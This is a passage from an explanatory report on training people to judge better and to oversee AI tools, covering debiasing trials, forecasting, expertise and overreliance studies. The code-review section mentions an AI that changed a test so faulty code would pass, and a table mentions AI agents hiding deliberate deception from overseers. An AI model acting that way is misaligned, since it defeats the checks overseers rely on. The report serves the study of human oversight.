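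The questions mixed scientific and everyday subjects. One described a claim that the bald eagle population was growing, based on volunteers reporting 35% more sightings. The student had to see that there might simply have been more volunteers, so it mattered whether sightings of other birds had also risen. Other questions were versions of Wason's puzzle, and a set of verbal questions checked for general improvement.

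Verbal scores rose a little in every field. Statistical and methodological reasoning rose only in psychology and medicine, which deal constantly with uncertain evidence about people. The published test statistics imply that third-year psychology students scored about 1.3 standard deviations above first-years, and third-year medical students about half a standard deviation above. Law students did not improve significantly on these questions, but they did improve on the if-then puzzles when Lehman and colleagues retested them, presumably because contracts and statutes are full of conditions. Chemistry students improved on neither the statistical and methodological questions nor the if-then puzzles.

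These students were not assigned to their fields at random, and psychology may attract people who would have improved anyway. But general maturity can't easily explain why the gains match what each field teaches so closely. The chemistry result is weak on its own because only 18 students were retested, and the differences between fields on the if-then puzzles were not statistically significant. A partial repeat at the University of California, Los Angeles, adds evidence that the gain depends on what people study, even within one department. Students of social, developmental and clinical psychology improved, while psychology students in fields closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, changed little.

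A chapter in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* gives the example of a diner named Catherine, who is disappointed when she returns to a restaurant that served her an excellent meal. It is more likely that the first meal was unusually good, even for that restaurant, than that the chef has got worse. The next meal was therefore likely to be closer to the restaurant's average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with doctorates in science nearly always give this kind of explanation, but most of them had studied for years first, which is much more training than a hospital would pay for.

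### A thinking course, and a year of school

A year-long school course in thinking falls between the half-hour lesson and the graduate degree in length. Herrnstein, Nickerson and colleagues described the best-known trial of such a course in *Teaching Thinking Skills* (1986). Over 400 seventh-grade pupils in Venezuela took lessons in skills such as classifying, reasoning from language, solving problems and making decisions, while a similar number in matched classes had their ordinary lessons. By the end of the year, the pupils on the course had gained more than the others. Their advantage was largest on tests the researchers had written to cover the skills in the course, and smaller on standard tests of mental ability.

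The gain on the standard tests is still a better result than memory exercises have produced against active controls. However, it took many hours of teaching, and the students were 12- and 13-year-olds, some of whom may have been learning for the first time how to approach a problem on paper. Professional overseers have usually had that kind of teaching already.

Ordinary schooling also raises IQ. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education adds between one and five IQ points. The estimate depended on how studies accounted for more intelligent children staying in school longer. Studies that adjusted for earlier intelligence test scores found a gain of about one point a year. Studies of laws that forced children to stay in school longer found about two.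 Studies that compared children just old enough to enter a school year with those just too young found about five. The overall average was 3.4 points, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

Researchers disagree about whether those IQ points reflect better thinking in general or only some of the particular skills on the test that school teaches, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied about a thousand Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests at about 70. More educated people did better in old age than their childhood scores predicted. The explanation that fit the data best was that education had improved scores on some of the tests directly, rather than through a general ability common to all of them. However, the 2018 meta-analysis found gains on many kinds of test, as one would expect if general ability had risen, though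 a school that teaches many things could produce the same pattern.

The dispute matters for theories of intelligence, but less for anyone designing a course for overseers. Whichever side is right, a full year of school produces a gain of a fraction of a standard deviation. A two-day course in critical thinking is therefore unlikely to raise general ability noticeably, and a sensible course would aim at particular errors instead.

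### Lessons against bias

Most recent courses of that kind try to reduce cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies that could be combined for the main estimate, students who took the lessons made fewer of these errors than students who did not, by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). This means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones.

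Researchers mostly tested the lessons on the same biases they taught, so this result should be compared with near transfer from cognitive training, where memory exercises did about as well, and not with the near-zero far transfer. Swaryandini and colleagues rated all 54 trials as having an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and they saw some signs of publication bias. The lessons hardly reduced some errors, such as judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. It remained unclear whether the lessons changed any decision outside a classroom.

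A programme funded by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies to help their analysts produced larger effects. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and how to counter them. The game also put players in situations that tempted them into the errors, showed them how biased their choices had been, and gave them practice. Another video and game covered three more biases. Right after training, bias scores had fallen by at least 32% with the games and 19% with the videos. Two or three months later, the reductions were still at least 24% with the games and 19% with the videos.

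Part of these reductions probably comes from taking the test more than once. In a later experiment, people who watched a video unrelated to bias also showed less bias at the follow-up than before, though they improved less than people who played the games. Morewedge and colleagues showed that the improvement extended to question formats the training had not used, but all the questions were still about bias, and people who have just had a lesson on bias know what to look for.

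*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of training on experienced professionals, who might have been expected to gain less. The participants were 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government, more than half of all such analysts in the country, and 118 master's students. Before and after about 40 minutes of training, they answered questions that measured confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

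The analysts started out less biased than the students, both on questions about national risk and on unrelated ones, and the two groups improved by about the same amount. After the training, the analysts still chose the biased answer about 35% of the time, even on the set of questions where they did best. Everyone took the training, so the study can't separate its effect from that of answering similar questions twice in one session. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also report that the people who were most biased at the start improved the most, but regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if the training did nothing.

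Still, the professionals in the study had as much to gain on these questions as students did. This counts against dismissing the research on the grounds that professionals are too experienced to benefit from a lesson designed for students.

### A test that nobody announced

One weakness of all these studies is that people knew, or could easily guess, that they were being tested for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. They studied graduate business students at HEC Paris, who could sign up for a free session with one of the games, which the school described as a way to improve managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a business case in an ordinary class, with different teachers and no mention of the game. Because of the timetable, 182 of the 290 students in the analysis worked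 on the case after playing the game, and the other 108 did so before.

In the case, the student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to enter a race on a cold day. The prize money and the story favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and looks inconclusive, while another shows the races without failures. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail. The case is based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and the game had contained nothing like it.

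Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. This is a fall of 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. The journal's abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* also gives 19%. The accepted manuscript instead says that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which the percentages don't support. *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) repeats the 29% figure for general readers.

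Students chose their own sessions, so the more careful ones may have played the training game early. The trained group scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, though the game itself may have caused that. The effect remained after adjustment for those scores, grades and work experience. It also appeared among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, before or after, and who should have been similar to each other. In this group, 50% of those who played before the case chose to race, compared with 86% of those who played after. The group is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

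A harder problem is that withdrawing was the right answer, so a game that simply made people more cautious would have produced the same result. The trained students were also less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues suggest that the study eases the worry about overcorrection, since training led more people to the better choice. But a single case in which doubt was correct can't rule out overcorrection. The study needed a second case, where the data favoured racing, to test whether trained students also withdrew from races they should have entered.

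For an overseer, this is the difference between catching errors and overturning correct answers. Suppose the game helped a radiologist as much as it helped the students, raising the share of an AI tool's errors that the radiologist catches by 13.4 percentage points. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the radiologist would catch nearly seven more errors in every 1,000 scans. But an increase of 0.7 percentage points in the share of correct findings that the radiologist overturns would cancel the gain in accuracy.

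*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) screened 52 studies of training against bias. Only 12 adequately measured whether the effect lasted at least two weeks, and only one, the HEC study, tested whether the effect transferred to a realistic decision that people did not know was a test. The review concludes that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

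Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer. The difference was about 13 students in every 100, but the error doesn't affect their conclusion. They also suspect that players learn a narrow trick, such as "look for evidence against", without changing their underlying tendency. That may well be true, but if the trick works on scans, the distinction shouldn't matter to a hospital. The review also excluded studies of judgment in a broader sense, so its count of one leaves out some of the best evidence on reasoning training, which comes from forecasting.

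### Forecasting the news

Between 2011 and 2015, the same US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university teams competed to predict world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them between 100 and 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned the volunteers to training or to a control group. The researchers scored forecasts against what happened, so nobody could do well by guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

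The training never took more than an hour. It taught people to begin with a comparison class. For example, before asking whether a particular government will fall this year, they would find out how often governments like it fall in any year. The training also covered how far to move an estimate when new evidence arrives, why averaging several independent estimates helps, and which biases commonly distort judgments of probability. Later versions added lessons on international politics.

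The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the missile test will happen and it does, the error is 0.3 and the score is 0.3² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the error is 0.7 and the score is 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these numbers but leaves percentage comparisons unchanged.) Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score the most.

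Trained forecasters scored better than the control group in all four years. The improvement was 10% or 11% in the first year, depending on the version of the training, then 12%, 6% and 7%. For scale, a forecaster who always gives 60% to the outcome that happens would score 0.16. Lowering that score by 10%, to 0.144, corresponds to giving 62% instead. Forecasters don't differ very much from one another, so even these small gains were roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between them.

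This is stronger evidence than any of the classroom trials. The questions were real and varied, the training came weeks or months before many of the answers, and the Brier score penalizes both too much doubt and too little. A lesson that only made people hesitant would have pulled their forecasts towards 50% and worsened their scores whenever they had been confidently right. However, the control group had no alternative lesson, and the analysis covered only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who stayed, the groups may have differed in other ways. Trained forecasters didn't spend more time on the work (3.7 hours a week, against 4.1 for the control group), but in some years they revised their forecasts more often, and part of their advantage seems to have come from that.

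It is less certain which part of the hour of training helped. Trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives their average Brier score as 0.17, against 0.26 for the next best principle. People may have used comparison classes when the question was easy, so this doesn't prove that the principle made forecasts more accurate. The lessons on politics showed no such link with accuracy.

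Starting from a comparison class is also the most promising rule for overseers. For an AI's answer, the comparison class is the similar answers the AI has already given, and the starting estimate is the share that were right. A radiologist who thinks this way would need stronger grounds to overrule a tool that is right 99% of the time than one that is right 80%. But nobody in the tournament had a task like this. The forecasters could choose their questions, read for as long as they liked and change their minds later, and an overseer with 15 seconds per answer can do none of that.

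### Choosing people, and averaging them

The Good Judgment Project also tried methods other than training, and some improved accuracy more than training did. The simplest was to identify the best 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65, so their success was mostly not luck. AI Impacts notes that superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters predicting 100 days ahead.

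AI Impacts ranks the influences on accuracy by importance and by how well the evidence supports them. Past performance comes first, and teamwork, intelligence and knowledge of the subject also rank above the hour of training. The order is a rough judgment. The project's own regression, which left out past performance and teams, put training slightly ahead of both practice and mental ability. The factors in the regression together explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Training has the advantage that an organisation can give it to its existing staff.

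The project's official forecasts combined many people's answers. Averaging helps for a reason that is easy to work through. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast is 70%, with a squared error of 0.09. The gap of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and the relation always holds:

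squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The average can therefore never do worse than the group's typical member, and its advantage is largest when people disagree. It can do worse than the best member, and if everyone makes the same error, the average has that error too.

The project averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and to those who updated often, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The argument for this last step is that if several people with different information each arrive at 70%, their combined information probably justifies more than 70%. Pushing the result is controversial, and one expert told AI Impacts that its success in the tournament was a fluke.

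Using all these methods together, the project beat a simple average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. In the earlier example, the hour of training raised the probability a person gave to what happened from 60% to 62%. A 60% better score would raise it to about 75%. Selection, teamwork, training and weighting all contributed, so the improvement didn't come from averaging alone. The best individuals gained little from averaging, and in the second year one superforecaster beat the combined forecast.

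### Structured methods for analysts

Intelligence agencies were trying to improve judgment long before the tournament, mainly by teaching procedures. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop people from settling on a favourite early and collecting support for it, the same fault the games tried to correct.

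The method is plausible, and agencies recommended it for years with very little testing. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 British analysts a problem that required them to use statistical evidence to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. Half had just been trained in the method and used it. The other half had no such training and worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which pieces of information were useful, but their probabilities were less consistent with one another, and slightly less accurate, than those of the untrained analysts.

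A likely reason is that the method shows how to sort evidence but not how to turn it into a probability. In its basic form, it counts the items that don't fit each explanation. This gives a slight mismatch much the same weight as a serious one, and there is no built-in way to account for how common each explanation was to begin with.

Mandel and colleagues then adjusted the analysts' answers mathematically, without teaching the analysts anything. Many analysts had given probabilities that couldn't all be true. For example, if an analyst rates four explanations, exactly one of which must be correct, at 40%, 40%, 30% and 30%, the total is 140%. The smallest adjustment that brings the total to 100% subtracts ten percentage points from each. Correcting every analyst's answers in a similar way and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

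One small study with an artificial problem doesn't show that every structured method fails. In the first year of the forecasting tournament, one version of the training taught people to question their assumptions and work through best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already did. It improved accuracy as much as the version based on probability. The arithmetic repairs also require several people to judge the same question and answer in numbers. A hospital could arrange that for its most difficult scans, but could hardly do so for all of them. Where it is possible, the arithmetic is cheaper than a course and probably more effective.

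### How long the gains last and how far they reach

Most of the follow-ups are short. The longest in the review by Korteling and colleagues came 12 weeks after training, and playing a game twice often preserved more of the benefit than playing it once. At HEC Paris, 63% of the 57 students who got the racing case six or seven weeks after the game chose to race, compared with 57% of those who got it within 11 days and 72% of untrained students. Sellier and colleagues found no significant decline between the two trained groups, but with so few people, the nine-point gap between the later group and the untrained students could easily be chance. The forecasters have the best record, keeping their lead over the control group through each nine-month season, but they used what they had learned nearly every week. A radiologist who takes a course in January and first needs it in June is in a much worse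 position because she has had no such practice.

Regular use may also explain why forecasting training helped with so many kinds of question. Its principles applied to nearly everything the volunteers did, whether the subject was Syria or the euro, so they rarely had to work out whether the principles were relevant. The graduate students' reasoning improved across everyday subjects their professors had never mentioned, but only where they could use a rule the professors had taught.

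A good hour of training is therefore likely to improve overseers' judgments by a few tenths of a standard deviation at best, in cases where a known rule applies. Some oversight involves such cases, such as deciding how much to trust a tool or whether a run of bad results is more than chance. These decisions need the statistical habits that the lessons teach, so the training is worth an hour. It will do little for a radiologist who doesn't recognize a faint grey patch as blood.

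## Why does skill stay within its domain, and what kind of practice stretches it?

An experienced radiologist recognises the grey patch as blood because she has seen hundreds of bleeds. Much of what psychologists know about this kind of recognition comes from studying chess players.

### What a chess master sees

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters think of the good moves sooner than weaker players do, though they don't consider more moves or search further ahead. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds.

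In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They showed the players positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, for five seconds each. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

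A better general memory would have helped the master with the random boards too. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind, but a master sees a familiar group of four or five pieces as one item, so five items cover 20 pieces or more. A beginner's items are mostly single pieces. By a common estimate, a master knows about 50,000 of these patterns, which take years of play to learn.

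Three players is a small sample, and later experiments found that strong players do remember random boards slightly better than weak ones, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. In other experiments, players remembered a real position less well in mirror image, even though nearly all the relations between the pieces were the same, which shows how specific the patterns are.

If a chess master's skill suffers when someone flips the board, there is little reason to expect it to help with mathematics or CT scans. In *Once Upon a Time There Was Far Transfer*, Sala (2017) doubts cognitive training in general because experts rely on perceptual information that has hardly any use in other fields.

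### One patient says little about the next

Medicine looks like a better place to find a general skill, since doctors in every specialty have to reason from symptoms to causes. The classic study is Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978), in *Medical Problem Solving*. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, describes how their group and another in Canada watched experienced doctors and students interview simulated patients and explain their thinking. Everyone used much the same method. They thought of several possible diagnoses within a few minutes, then spent the rest of the interview gathering evidence for and against each one. The experienced doctors thought of better diagnoses than the students, but no more of them and no sooner.

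Doctors' success with one patient also poorly predicted their success with the next. The correlations between problems were typically 0.1 to 0.3, so performance on one problem accounted for only 1% to 9% of the variation in performance on another. Researchers call this case specificity. *Clinical Reasoning*, an article for medical teachers, reports little consistency in performance even between problems with the same diagnosis. Elstein and Schwarz (2002) reviewed this research in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* and concluded that accuracy depends more on a doctor's mastery of the content than on strategy.

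Part of the inconsistency may be measurement error, as Kreiter and Bergus suggest in *Case Specificity*. A single case is a very short test, and luck matters a lot in short tests.

Low correlations between single cases are also compatible with real differences in overall skill. If any two cases correlate at r, a standard formula gives the correlation between the average of k cases and the average of another k:

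kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, scores on two sets of ten cases correlate at 0.71, and scores on two sets of thirty correlate at 0.88. A hospital that tests a prospective overseer on two scans therefore learns almost nothing, but it would learn a good deal from thirty. The formula can't show what the better doctors have in common, which could equally be a general ability to reason or a wider knowledge of medicine.

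Norman reports that most attempts to link medical skill with memory for a patient's details failed, perhaps because a doctor can ignore most of the facts, while a chess player has to keep track of every piece. Medical experts can also rely on more than patterns. When kidney specialists faced very difficult cases, they used far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful. In another experiment, students who learned why a disease causes its symptoms could still diagnose it well after a delay, while students who had only memorised the symptoms got worse within a week. Norman recommends practice with many examples, and these results suggest that each example should come with an explanation.

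### When experience produces skill

Years of seeing examples don't always make someone an expert. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others who made good decisions quickly. The two expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the person must have had enough chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

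Firefighting meets both conditions, since a building about to collapse usually shows signs of it and the commander soon learns whether he read them correctly. Stock picking lacks reliable cues, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would have risen already. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would get typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

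People can't detect these problems by how sure they feel, because confidence often has little to do with accuracy. They may also be expert in only part of their job. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a radiologist may be very good at finding bleeds but not know when an AI tool tends to miss them.

The table applies the two conditions to some common oversight tasks. The entries are judgments about how each task usually works, not measurements.

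| Oversight task | Are there regular cues? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an AI tool's reading of head scans | Yes for bleeding; the tool's own weak spots may change with an update | Sometimes; later scans or surgery may settle the matter, but another doctor may be the one who sees them |
| Reviewing AI-written code | Often; many faults leave signs in the code | Quick if a test fails; a security hole may stay hidden for months |
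| Rating a chatbot's answers | Good for facts that can be looked up, poor for advice about someone's life | Rarely; raters may learn only whether other raters agreed |
| Approving an AI's ranking of job applicants | Weak; success at work depends on much that an application leaves out | Slow and partial; nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done |
| Watching an AI agent for deliberate deception | Uncertain; a deceptive agent may hide the signs | Almost none outside staged tests |

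An organisation can do more about feedback than about cues. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with a tool that is right 99% of the time. The tool makes an error about every two days, so she would need around 400 working days to encounter 200 errors, and she might never learn which ones she missed. A collection of 200 past errors with known answers could give her the same experience in a few days. A similar collection would help much less with hiring, because an application may not contain the information needed to judge the candidate. Practice without reliable cues may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

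### Learning from mistakes

Error management training encourages learners to make mistakes, whereas most training tries to prevent them. Learners get some basic information and then difficult tasks to work out for themselves. The trainer tells them to expect mistakes and learn from each one, but doesn't give them the solution.

*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. On average, people who had error management training scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than people who had other training. The advantage was only 0.20 on tasks like those in the training, but 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution (adaptive transfer). An advantage of 0.80 means that the average learner does better than about 79% of the comparison group. There was no significant advantage during the training, so a manager who judged the courses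 by how well people performed in the sessions could easily choose the wrong one.

Keith and Frese expected the method to work only when learners could see their mistakes. A misplaced table in a document is obvious, but a poor database search may return a long list of results that looks fine to a beginner. Studies with clear feedback had an average advantage of 0.56, and those with unclear feedback had no significant advantage, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The blogger niplav (2024) writes in the review *Transfer Learning in Humans* that the advantage appears only with clear feedback, but these data can't establish that. It is still a sensible rule for oversight, because a reviewer who approves a hidden fault and never hears about it can't learn from the mistake.

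Even "adaptive" transfer in these studies was fairly near, because 21 of the 24 taught people to use software or search databases and then tested them on new problems in the same kind of program. The results suggest that this training can extend a skill within a domain, but they don't show that the skill carries over to another. Most participants were students. When a study had tests of different difficulty, Keith and Frese counted only the hardest, which may have made the method look more effective. Its advantage over free exploration without the encouraging messages was only 0.19, so much of the benefit probably comes from letting people work things out for themselves.

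Other evidence is less favourable. *Investigating the Impact of Training on Transfer*, a set of meta-analyses on complex technical tasks, found benefits from preventing learners' errors but none from exploratory learning. This is hard to reconcile with the more favourable evidence. The best method may depend on the task and on how much the learner already knows.

*Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, from the same German research group as Keith and Frese, describes an experiment in which 110 students learned a computer program. Students with higher cognitive ability did better on the later tasks if their training had steered them away from errors, but ability did not predict performance among those who had error management training. If that holds for overseers, good practice could partly make up for differences in general ability.

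### A trial with head scans

A recent trial tested this kind of training on the radiologist's task, though with emergency doctors. In *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 212 doctors in specialist training at seven US programmes to three versions of a one-hour online lesson. All three used the same nine head scans and written explanations. One group read the explanation of each scan first. The other two examined the scan and answered questions before they saw the explanation. One of these groups got easy questions, such as whether there was any bleeding. The other had to name the type and location of the bleeding, and made more mistakes.

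Everyone took a test immediately afterwards. On scans unlike those in the lesson, the group with hard questions scored 60.6%, the group with easy questions 45.2%, and the group that read the explanations first 40.9%. On familiar scans, all three scored about 75%, so a test that used only familiar scans would have missed the difference between the lessons.

Only 150 of the doctors finished the test, and the share who finished was lower in the group with hard questions (64%) than in the group that read first (80%). If the weaker doctors gave up on the hard questions, that group's average would look too high. But a similar share of the group with easy questions finished (68%), so uneven dropout can't easily explain the 15-point gap between the hard-question and easy-question groups.

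Aliaga and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the mistakes doctors made. Their statistical analysis supports this, but the hard questions also gave doctors practice in telling types of bleeding apart, which the easy ones didn't. That practice could have raised their scores even without the mistakes. The trial also didn't test whether the benefit lasted beyond the session. The result is still encouraging for hospitals, because a one-hour lesson with difficult questions improved performance on unfamiliar scans, and a hospital could write such questions about an AI tool's errors.

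People can also learn from others' mistakes, which matters in jobs where real mistakes are dangerous. In *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal), 59 experienced firefighters studied accounts of real incidents. One group read about commanders who had made serious errors, and the other read about commanders who had succeeded. Keith and Frese report that the group that read about errors later identified more problems in new scenarios. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) looked across studies of this kind of learning and found that people learned more from others' errors when they were given an explanation of what was wrong, or a prompt to work it out, than when they were given neither.

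### Variety and surprise

The order of practice matters too. Keith and Frese describe a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three hand movements. Some practised one movement many times before going on to the next, and others practised all three in random order. The first group did better during training, but the random-order group did better on a new task afterwards. A likely reason is that random order makes people work out each time which movement is needed, and a later task will require that too.

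Pilots' simulator training faces the same problem. If an engine always fails at the same point in take-off, a pilot can learn to carry out the drill at that moment without learning to recognise the failure. Better training would vary the fault, the weather and the phase of flight, and would include some sessions with no fault. The pilot then has to notice that something is wrong, decide what it is, and choose a response. Overseers need the same three skills, but they don't practise noticing a problem in an exercise called "find the error in this answer", because they already know there is one.

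### Accelerated expertise

Military trainers have tried to combine these ideas into a method for producing experts faster. niplav summarises it from *Accelerated Expertise*, a 2014 book by Hoffman and colleagues:

1. Find people who are demonstrably good at the job.
2. Interview them closely to discover what they notice and how they decide.
3. Build a library of difficult cases.
4. Turn the cases into simulations for trainees, with time for reflection and general principles if these help.
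5. Test whether the programme works.

The interviews need care because experts often can't say how they do what they do. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers took them through particular cases in detail and identified a range of cues. Some weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague then confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. A general reasoning course would not have taught these cues, because they are facts about sick babies.

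According to niplav, this kind of training works very well for the task it covers and sometimes makes learning more than ten times faster. However, niplav had read only about a fifth of the book and cites no trials to support the claim about faster learning.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a digital tutor, a computer program that taught navy technicians to maintain computer systems. Citing a 2020 review by the writer José Luis Ricón, niplav reports an improvement of 2.81 standard deviations. Taken at face value, this means that the average student of the tutor outperformed more than 99% of the comparison group.

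That figure warrants caution because an effect size depends on who is in the comparison group and how much their scores vary. A ten-point lead is one standard deviation if scores typically spread by ten points, but two if they spread by five. A test written around the tutor's own material would also produce a much larger effect than a test of the whole job. A gain in one technical field, however large, is no evidence of far transfer. The tutor's results suggest that intensive, specific teaching can achieve a great deal, but they should not be used to predict the results of other programmes.

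### A programme for people who check AI-written code

Suppose a software company wants its 40 reviewers of AI-written code to catch more mistakes. It could build a programme like the following.

The company first searches its records for AI-written code changes that reviewers approved but someone later had to fix. For each one, it saves the original request, the code, the AI's explanation and the fix. It also saves correct changes, especially ones that looked suspicious, so reviewers can practise leaving good code alone.

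An interviewer then asks the best reviewers about particular faults they caught. The question "What did you notice first in this file?" is more likely to bring out a usable cue than "What do you look for?", which will probably get a vague answer. One reviewer might have seen that the AI had changed a test so that faulty code would pass it. Another might have noticed that the program ignored an error message when it should have stopped.

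In the exercises, reviewers see a code change as they would at work, with the AI's confident explanation beside it. They must approve or reject it and point to any fault before reading why the code was right or wrong. The cases come in random order from different projects, and many contain no fault. Because the practice set needs far more faults than real work has, the company should tell reviewers the AI's true error rate. Otherwise they may come to expect a fault in every other file.

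Some cases will be bad, and trial runs can identify them. *The diagnostic expertise acceleration module (DEAM)* (2019) describes a similar library for children's doctors. Novices and experts all got the bronchiolitis cases right, so those may have been too easy. Nearly everyone failed some of the fever cases, probably because the question or the diagnosis was unclear. The heart inflammation cases worked best because experts did well and novices improved from the first case to the second.

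To find out whether the programme works, the company randomly picks half the reviewers to take it, while the others spend the same hours on ordinary reviews. A month later, both groups review changes that neither has seen. These changes should contain at least one type of fault that the company kept out of the exercises, because the AI will make mistakes that aren't in the library.

The company has to measure how often reviewers reject good changes as well as how often they catch faulty ones. Suppose 95% of the AI's changes are correct, so that approving everything would be right for 950 changes in 1,000. Suppose also that reviewers without the programme catch 40% of the faulty changes and reject 2% of the good ones. They make the right decision on 951. If the programme raises the catch rate to 60% and nothing else changes, they get 961 right. If it also raises wrongful rejections to 4%,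 they get 942 right, which is worse than approving everything.

Detecting such a small rise takes many correct files. A reviewer who judges 50 of them will wrongly reject about one at a rate of 2% and two at 4%, a difference too small to support a conclusion. If each group has 20 reviewers who each judge 50 correct files, the expected totals are 20 and 40 wrong rejections, and the difference starts to be visible.

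The library will also go out of date. A new model will lack some of the old faults and have new ones, so the company has to keep adding cases and retest its reviewers on the new model's code. Reviewers who have learned why each fault was a fault should have less to relearn than those who have only memorised what it looked like.

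## Can people be trained to catch an AI's mistakes?

Overseers who learn only to distrust an AI can end up less accurate, like the radiologist who overturned too many correct findings. To improve, they need to learn to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Surveys of trust can't measure overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer, and separates it from trust, which is a state of mind. The opposite failure is underreliance, such as ignoring correct advice. Knowing the subject doesn't always prevent underreliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors rejected correct suggestions more often than laypeople did with most kinds of AI advice.

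### Distrust and discrimination

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in an experiment with 240 people. Each participant looked at 16 used-car adverts and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. They had all bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a dealer. An AI model, GPT-5.1, gave advice on every advert, and the researchers picked the adverts so that its advice agreed with three car experts 75% of the time. Nobody received training in catching errors, so the results show how an ordinary overseer might perform before training. The table gives the results per 1,000 decisions.

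| | Participant accepted the advice | Participant overrode the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 542 | 208 |
| AI was wrong | 153 | 97 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who overrode wrong advice was right. Participants made 639 correct decisions, 542 by following right advice and 97 by overriding wrong advice, for an accuracy of 63.9%. Always following the AI would have given 75%. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

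The participants had some ability to tell wrong advice from right, overriding wrong advice 39% of the time and right advice 28% of the time. Someone who overrode 30.5% of the advice at random would have scored about 60%. But to beat an AI that is right 75% of the time, people have to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate they override right advice, and the participants' rate was only 1.4 times as high.

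The next table shows how different courses would change these people's accuracy if each course moved the override rates by ten percentage points.

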